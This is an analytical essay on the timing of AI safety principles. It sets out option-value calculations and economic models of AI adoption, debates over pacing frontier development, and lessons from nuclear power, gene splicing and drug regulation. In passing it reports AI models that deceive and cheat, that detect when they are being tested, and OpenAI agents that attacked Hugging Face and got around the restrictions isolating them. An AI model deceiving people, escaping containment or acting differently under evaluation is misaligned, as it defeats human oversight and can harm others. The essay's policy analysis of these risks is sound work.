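Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real and would cost 1,000. A rule that fully prevents it costs 2 in the first period and 8 afterwards. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the danger is real. If it is real, it strikes before then with probability q.

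A permanent rule adopted now costs 2 + 8 = 10. A legislature that waits pays nothing in the 95 per cent of cases where the danger is unreal. If the danger is real, either it strikes early and costs 1,000, or the legislature learns the truth in time and pays 8 for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is

0.05 × [1,000q + 8(1 − q)] = 0.4 + 49.6q

This is less than 10 if q is below about 19 per cent. So waiting can be the better choice even though the danger is serious and doing nothing at all would lead to an average loss of 50.

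Suppose the legislature can repeal an early rule if the danger turns out not to be real. The rule always costs 2 in the first period, but it adds the other 8 only 5 per cent of the time, so its expected cost is 2.4. Waiting is then better only if q is below about 4 per cent. Being able to repeal the rule lowers its expected cost by 7.6, more than three-quarters of the cost of a permanent rule.

That calculation assumes people learn just as much with the rule in place, but a rule that keeps a model off the market also stops anyone from seeing how customers would use it. Let s be the chance that people still learn the truth in the first period under the rule. If they don't, the legislature will sensibly keep the rule, since dropping it would save 8 but risk an expected loss of 50. The early rule then costs

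2 + 8 × [0.05 + 0.95(1 − s)] = 10 − 7.6s

| Early rule | Expected cost | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 10 | 19% |
| Repealable, and people learn as much as without it | 2.4 | 4% |
| Repealable, but people have only an even chance of learning the truth | 6.2 | 12% |
| Repealable, but people learn nothing | 10 | 19% |

The same formula applies if everyone learns the truth but the legislature has only a chance s of repealing the rule. If learning and repeal each have a 50 per cent chance, the loss from the early rule is 8.1 and the break-even is about 16 per cent. A scheduled review is therefore worth little if the rule has prevented anyone from gathering the evidence the review needs. A rule that allowed a limited release and required reports might preserve more of the option than a ban would, provided the release wasn't dangerous.

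Nobody knows q for any serious AI risk, and it is larger if people take a long time to notice failures. Forecasters also disagree about the 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. If that chance were only 1 per cent, waiting would never be worse than the permanent rule, and it would be better than an easily repealed one if q was below about 20 per cent. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely could therefore still favour an early rule, but only if the rule was cheap and the legislature could be trusted to repeal it.

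### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model in which slow adoption looks very attractive. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability, μ, that the new technology will cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. While no disaster happens, people grow more optimistic according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

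dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that was coming would take 20 years to arrive on average. By the formula, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt first, and adoption usually speeds up as fear of a disaster fades. In the example, half of the adopting sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent. It takes almost 60 years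 if the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, mainly because its damage also grows faster. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future. If the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

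In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the harm it might do to others, or creating a "regulatory sandbox", which would let sectors with low potential damage use it freely and make the rest wait until a disaster seemed sufficiently unlikely.

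The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight. The 60-year figure is partly a result of assuming growth of 3.8 per cent, which is very close to the discount rate. At growth of 4 per cent or more, the model doesn't work because the value of the future becomes infinite, so it can't help someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth. The assumption that matters most for the timing of safety principles is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

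In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so only full use is certain to show whether AI is harmful.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and damage of 5 if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI fully if the chance of harm was below 20 per cent, and otherwise not at all. If the chance is 30 per cent, full use in the first period loses 0.5 on average, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless and people can keep using it in the second period,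 and that prospect is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 today. Since 0.63 is more than 0.5, the trial is worth making, as long as people can give up AI if it proves harmful.

If they can't give it up, learning has a different effect on optimists and pessimists. With a 15 per cent chance of harm, the planner would have adopted AI fully without any learning, but now adopts about 73 per cent of it and waits for news. With a 22 per cent chance, the planner would have adopted none, but now tries about 44 per cent. (These figures follow directly from the payoffs in the model. Two of the formulas in Gans's January 2024 manuscript seem to contain algebra slips.) The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption:

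| How people learn | If they can give up AI later | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The two models differ mainly because Gans makes learning depend on use. Irreversibility weakens his case for adopting quickly but doesn't always remove it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which they suggest could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

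Either assumption can be right, depending on the risk. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how people respond, which laboratories can't reproduce well. Developers can learn a good deal about loss of control from simulations and replayed incidents, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption seems closer to the truth for that risk, although the results are less reliable when models can tell they are being tested.

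Gans's model also overestimates learning by doing in some ways. It assumes that full use reveals the truth for certain, but a hiring tool can reject good applicants for years without anyone noticing. It also assumes that there is always a second period in which people can apply the lesson. That is reasonable for harms that have precedents, such as those to jobs and cybersecurity, which were Gans's main concern. It is false for a catastrophe that nobody survives. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

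Investing in limiting the damage, such as through better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, makes experiments less harmful. But Gans notes that it also makes learning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. He would also fund several ways of building AI, since discovering that one is harmful is of little use without an alternative.

### Slowing down

A government can let a technology grow while limiting how fast it does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses one model in which people learn both as a technology spreads and as time passes. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far a company may scale up in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a developer serve 10,000 customers this quarter and 100,000 the next, but keep the limit at 10,000 if the first group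 ran into trouble.

The regulator in this model knows no more than the company, and the company is more willing to take risks than the public because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures more than its share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows privately. Roughly, if a company that likes risk chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and the public benefits from the slower pace in either case. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without committing to it in advance.

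Researchers can also use the time to make a technology safer, as well as to learn how dangerous it is, and the result still holds when Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model. But they model a single company with no competitors, and they don't say where the limit should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it.

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked for something similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly without halting training. Two developments had convinced him. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

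- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices in the same way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
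- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the slowdown that others proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have made good use of the time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 proposal was premature.

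Keeping a decision open has option value only if people learn while they wait, and the faster they learn, the more valuable it is to wait. Replacing models less often also gives each one a longer record. A developer that replaced its model every twelve months instead of every six would need half as many independent copies to demonstrate the same yearly level of safety. But a slowdown produces this benefit only if companies and evaluators use the time to study the models they have.

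### Objections, and rivals who don't slow down

Several other executives supported Amodei. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, and said companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Altman also said pacing didn't mean stopping. He expected safety work to slow progress, but thought it would still be rapid (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*).

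Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, made a similar argument to Anthropic and OpenAI, telling them, "You guys are the frontier." He thought they should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, without seeking special treatment from regulators, Asianet Newsable reports.

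This challenge is fair because the only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow anything by itself. OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model for about two weeks, so a company can act alone. But while a company can take a short pause without losing its place in the market, it's much less clear that it could take an extra year.

Others suspect the motives behind the proposal. The investor Michael Burry called it self-serving, since a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors and talk of danger could generate publicity before they sold shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the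 public. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic set the limit, but they don't show that the limit is a bad idea. Evaluators with real access would make it easier to tell whether a company was using safety as an excuse.

Rivals are the harder problem. Suppose the worked example has two companies and, if the danger is real, each independently has a 16 per cent chance of setting it off before anyone knows. Then q is about 29 per cent, and the loss from waiting for evidence is about 15. If one company slows down enough to halve its own chance, q falls to about 23 per cent and the loss to 11.7. If both do, q falls to about 15 per cent and the loss to 8.0. The loss from a permanent early rule is 10, so waiting is better only if both companies slow down and the slowdown itself adds less than 2. A rule that the legislature could easily repeal has a loss of 2.4, lower than any of these.

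One company's restraint lowers the risk in this example, but in practice its customers might move to the faster rival, which would then have more money to speed up. Leicht put the leaders' head start at about nine months, so if the leading companies took an extra year or two over the next stage, as Amodei suggests, and nobody else slowed down, competitors could also overtake them before the work was finished.

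Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he thought the United States had to keep its lead over China. Mint describes a more general objection, that even a feasible pause couldn't last while each country fears falling behind the other. Amodei's answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to protect American models better against theft and copying. This might preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down safely, but it also makes an agreement with China harder to reach. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

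An agreement would work only if each side could check that the other was complying. In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for tools to verify a slowdown and a way to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that some experts compare such a deal to nuclear arms control. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would have companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model failed.

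The letter's supporters didn't all want an immediate slowdown. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI development at some point. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that governments and companies must do the groundwork before then, or they will either be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Someone who thinks it is too early to slow down could still fund inspection methods and negotiate the terms of an agreement now, to have the choice later.

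## When other technologies got their safety principles

For other technologies, governments and scientists have also had to choose between acting early and waiting. American officials had been licensing nuclear reactors for about 30 years before they stated how much risk was acceptable. Biologists restricted gene splicing before it had hurt anyone, then loosened the restrictions. American drug companies didn't have to show that a new medicine was safe until one had killed more than 100 people. The three cases differ in the principle people set, how much experience they had by then, the problems the timing caused, and how they later revised the principle.

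### Nuclear power's early principle

The United States adopted safety goals for nuclear reactors in 1986, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its ten fundamental safety principles in 2006. The main ideas in both documents are much older, although the dates make nuclear power look like the best precedent for waiting.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to ensure "adequate protection" of public health. Congress didn't define the phrase. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the AEC told Congress in a 1956 letter that designers should identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, reduce the chance of such accidents to an acceptable minimum, and use containment and isolation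 to protect the public if one happened anyway. In a 1957 report quoted by the NRC (2016), the AEC added that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

Engineers call this defence in depth. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2016), traces the term to the trench systems of the First World War. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with the example of a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however well built that engine is. Using different types of engine makes the ship safer still, because a single fault is less likely to stop them all.

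The AEC had little experience to draw on. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists basic questions that experience with test reactors had not settled, such as how radiation would affect the materials in a reactor and how well steel would hold up under stress. No one could calculate how likely an accident was, either. Defence in depth suited these conditions because designers could add a backup pump without knowing how often the first would fail.

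The words "acceptable minimum" left a lot to the AEC's judgement, and the AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A year later, a group of utilities applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor beside Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts had reservations, but the AEC granted a construction permit. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966. Defence in depth worked, because the building contained the radioactive material, but the case also shows that a vague principle is dangerous when the agency applying it wants the industry to grow.

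The US Atomic Energy Commission wrote more specific requirements as engineers learned more. In 1971, after companies had ordered dozens of reactors, it adopted its General Design Criteria. One of them calls for two independent systems, based on different design principles, to control the nuclear reaction.

Later accidents mostly changed the details. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. The plant had several emergency cooling systems, as defence in depth required, but their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. Operators improvised a way to keep the core covered with water. The NRC later wrote detailed rules on how to separate and protect cables, but it didn't need to change the principle that one failure must not defeat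 every safeguard.

### Putting a number on "safe enough"

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, suggested that regulators decide how often they would accept an accident of a given size. But nobody had a method for estimating the risk from a whole plant until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. The study used probabilistic risk assessment, tracing what could follow from an event such as a broken pipe, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

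Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and human error as important risks, but regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. In a near miss in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

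The accident ended without a major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC. Afterwards, the agency paid much more attention to operator training, small equipment failures and plants' operating histories. The accident also led a presidential commission and the NRC's own investigators to ask the agency to explain how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's outside advisers proposed trial goals in 1980. The agency published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in 1983. It tested the revised goals for two years, during which its staff could not use them to license plants.

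The final version, of August 1986, states that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. It also states that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical limits support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
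- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the limit on prompt deaths was about 1 in 2 million a year.

The trial changed the goals in several ways. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so a plant could have exposed its neighbours to a higher risk as long as the risk to people farther away was low enough to offset it. The NRC also dropped a limit of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years and a formula for weighing the cost of safety improvements. It left sabotage out of the goals because nobody had a basis for measuring the risk. A similar exclusion for AI would leave out most kinds of deliberate misuse.

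The NRC could not have derived these numbers from thirty years of operation. By the rule of three, confirming even the limit that it dropped would take 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt, and the world's reactors combined still haven't run that long. The NRC chose 0.1 per cent because it thought that people near a plant should then have no special reason for concern, which is a value judgement. Estimates of whether a plant met the limits remained shaky. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group often critical of the industry, compares two plants in Tennessee that share a design and an owner. In the original calculations, Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but in later ones it was only twice as likely.

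### Whether the late documents created anything

The 1986 goals mostly recorded what American regulators were already doing. During the two-year trial, NRC staff compared the goals with a few earlier decisions and found that the goals would generally have led to the same results, though this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The NRC (1999) acknowledged that its older regulations rested mostly on experience, testing and expert judgement, without numerical estimates of risk.

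The number was the new part, and it had practical effects. The goals were not a regulation, but they influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must make improvements (Travers 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). Without a number, a regulator has no clear reason to stop asking for more safeguards. Being able to estimate risk also changed how some people understood defence in depth. According to the NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, plant designers generally saw layers of protection as the way to make a plant safe. Others came to see them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the risk estimates.

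The IAEA's ten principles came later still and contained even less that was new. Among other things, they make the operator mainly responsible for safety, require a facility's benefits to outweigh its radiation risks, and require everyone involved to make all practical efforts to prevent accidents, mainly through defence in depth. The IAEA combined three sets of principles from the 1990s, which drew on older ones, into a single text that its member states agreed on in 2006. Most of the industry had adopted the text's contents decades earlier.

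Britain first required operators to argue that their plants were safe, and later published principles for judging those arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles, first published in 1979 and revised several times since, to judge very different arguments consistently. The principles cover subjects such as site selection, engineering, human error and emergency planning. Operators don't have to follow each principle to the letter, but the law requires them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

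The principles also contain numerical targets, usually in pairs. The targets for the yearly chance that accidents at a site will kill a particular person living nearby are 1 in 10,000 (the upper level) and 1 in a million (the lower level). A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Between the two, inspectors press the operator to show that it can't reasonably do more, and below the lower level they generally turn to other matters. Unlike a single limit, a pair of targets gives a company a reason to keep improving after it meets the first one, without demanding perfection.

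Nuclear power is a poor example of an industry that waited for its principles, because regulators adopted the basic principle when they had almost no experience with commercial reactors. They then learned from accidents where it needed detailed rules. They did wait a long time to state how much risk was acceptable, and until then they had to decide case by case.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, producing recombinant DNA. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. No such accident had happened, and nobody could say how likely one was. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had already put off an experiment of this kind, asked scientists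 around the world to stop certain types of work until they understood the risks better.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. For riskier work they wanted both secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. AI researchers drew up their own principles at Asilomar in 2017.

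The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments, such as those with genes for the most powerful toxins. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. Private companies followed them voluntarily.

Evidence then came in quickly. In 1977 specialists who reviewed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by exposing mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria gave mice the infection far less easily than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times after that, still holding that precautions should match the risk but now estimating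 the risk to be lower. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

The early caution delayed work at some laboratories by months and required a few years of expensive containment, though the work turned out to be fairly safe. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the industry survived the rules, and American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, seven years after Asilomar.

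The NIH guidelines were close to the kind of early rule that loses the least in the worked example on option value, because the NIH could easily change them and people could keep learning while they were in force. Congress considered a law in the late 1970s but never passed one, so the NIH could revise the guidelines on the advice of a committee. The scientists restricted by the guidelines also had a strong interest in producing evidence for loosening them.

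Researchers have since done a vast number of these experiments without a known disaster, which suggests that the original danger was small and the caution may not have been necessary. But nobody had that evidence in 1975, and some of it came from experiments in which scientists deliberately created the feared situation on a small scale. The organisers also kept the meeting narrow by largely setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which would have been much harder to agree on.

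### Medicines and the deaths that came first

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without finding out whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but did no safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

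Reformers had been trying to get a draft of a stronger law through Congress since 1933, four years before the poisonings. The deaths increased political support for a stronger law, and in June 1938 Congress passed one that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The 1938 law helped keep thalidomide off the US market. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time doctors connected it to severe birth defects in 1961, it had harmed around 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the drug because the company seeking approval hadn't given her adequate evidence of safety. The country had far fewer cases, although the company had distributed samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

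Kelsey first doubted thalidomide because the data were weak, and later also because of reports of nerve damage. She didn't have to predict the birth defects to prevent most of them, because the law put the burden of proof on the company. This case is probably the best historical evidence for the kind of early principle Wasil and colleagues want for AI. But the outcome also depended on the FDA's ability to tell good evidence from bad, and thalidomide was one substance with one proposed use.

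Congress strengthened the law again in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had failed to object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble before the thalidomide story broke. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof that drugs worked would not have kept it off the market. Congress responded to the disaster by passing a bill drafted partly to deal with a different problem, much as Milton Friedman would have predicted.

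The change had drawbacks and benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and blamed the amendments. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 older products, it found that about 30 per cent lacked adequate evidence that they worked. In 1992, under pressure from AIDS patients, the agency began letting companies sell some drugs for serious diseases sooner, based on early evidence, and confirm the benefit later.

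### The three histories compared

| | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Medicines in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main principle | Several layers of protection (1950s); a stated limit on risk (1986) | Precautions that match the estimated risk (1975) | Show that a drug is safe (1938) and that it works (1962) |
| Experience at the time | Mostly government test reactors in the 1950s; about 30 years of licensing by 1986 | Two or three years of experiments, with no known harm | Decades of sales |
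| Main cost of the timing | Years of case-by-case judgement by an agency that also promoted the industry | Delays and expensive containment | More than 100 deaths before the 1938 law |
| How people revised it | Detailed rules after accidents; risk limits after a two-year trial | Repeated relaxation by an agency within a few years | New laws after disasters; faster approval for some drugs from 1992 |

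In all three cases, experience changed the detailed requirements more than the basic aim. Experience also didn't automatically improve the rules. The near miss at Davis-Besse had little effect, and Congress left drug reform unfinished for years. Biologists revised their rules fastest because an agency could amend them and someone was testing the assumptions behind them.

The medicines case also shows that the danger of waiting depends on the type of harm. Massengill's product killed people within days or weeks, and officials could trace the deaths to it and recover most of the remaining supply. People died because of the delay, but the mistake could still be corrected. A similar delay would be much more dangerous if the harm took years to notice or could spread without anyone selling a product.

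### Nuclear regulators' principles for AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) set out high-level principles for using AI in nuclear facilities in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance. They also acknowledge "limited experience" of AI in nuclear safety and security, so the principles rest mainly on decades of experience with other technology.

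The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. They are most cautious about a system that controls safety equipment and acts too fast for a person to check. Such a system has to work properly, or a more robust system has to be able to cope when it doesn't. Even a minor use can affect safety indirectly. For example, if an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, the turbine might stop unexpectedly more often, which would make the reactor shut down more often and put extra strain on its safety systems.

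Nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so the regulators can't apply anything like the risk limits of 1986. The AEC was in roughly the same position in the 1950s, and the regulators' advice is much like what it gave then. Operators should use the simplest technology that will do the job, keep safety systems separate and varied, and avoid depending on any single part. For example, a conventional device could block any command from the AI that fell outside a safe range. The regulators also warn that evidence of good performance can quickly go out of date if a system changes as it learns.

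This is a sensible way to set principles early, but it works best where engineers already know the safe range. A reactor has temperature and pressure limits that a simple device can enforce. A general-purpose AI agent with internet access has no comparable set of safe outputs, and OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions meant to isolate them.

Principles for safety equipment may also miss much of the AI that the industry uses. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes rapid adoption, largely without governance, in areas such as reactor design, materials research and everyday office work. The regulators, however, call the industry a slow adopter. Both can be right, since an engineer can use a chatbot to summarise a report long before anyone lets AI control a reactor. Verma and Williams worry that such small decisions could contribute to an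 accident many years later. At Fukushima, engineers had chosen the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that critics often object to the comparison because the two technologies differ, but she argues that it can still be useful. For instance, someone who works out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI has learned something about AI. Three of the difficulties with the comparison seem especially important for the timing of safety principles.

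One difference is speed. American regulators had 30 years to replace "acceptable minimum" with a number, and most of the country's commercial reactors during that time were variations on two basic designs. AI changes so much faster that, as Hatz points out, the part of nuclear history that is most relevant may change before researchers can study it. The biologists are a more encouraging precedent, since the NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after the Asilomar meeting, but AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

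The number of people who have to cooperate also matters. The AEC owned the nuclear fuel at first, and nobody could run a power reactor without a licence. In the 1970s relatively few laboratories could splice genes, and many depended on NIH money. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models today, so a government could supervise them in a similar way. But they don't rely on public grants, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. International rules are harder still. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took over a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. She adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

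Regulators can also adopt a nuclear practice in name only. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly argue, after a model has been trained, that it is safe to release because tests found nothing badly wrong. In nuclear engineering, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the plant closes. An AI developer following this approach would have to explain, before training, which hazards it expected and how its choice of data and training methods would reduce them.

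The last difficulty is the choice of cases. Hatz mentions that researchers can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise, that they often have only one case, and that the surviving records may be biased. Catastrophes also present a further problem. Historians can study Three Mile Island and thalidomide because people survived them and changed the rules. If a technology's first serious accident had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to count it as an example of waiting too long. A list of past technologies will therefore make learning from mistakes look safer than it is.

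The bias also runs the other way, because a useful technology stopped by early rules would have left little trace. Nuclear power may be a partial example. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and some people blame the kind of regulation Libby had feared. But orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and construction costs rose. Even with decades of records on every plant, historians still disagree about how much safety rules contributed to the decline.

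## What happened to AI principles set early and to those put off

People who favour early principles expect a company that commits itself in advance to keep its commitments when a dangerous capability appears. Those who favour waiting expect governments to act once the evidence arrives, and warn that principles written sooner will address the wrong problems and be hard to change. By December 2026 these predictions could be checked, but only roughly, because most of the evidence came from a few companies and governments over about three years.

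### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause if it couldn't. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it hoped to know more by the time it built such models. The policy was therefore a small trial of setting principles early and rules later.

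In the public record of its policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and in October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. That may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss things, but it also made the policy easier to follow.

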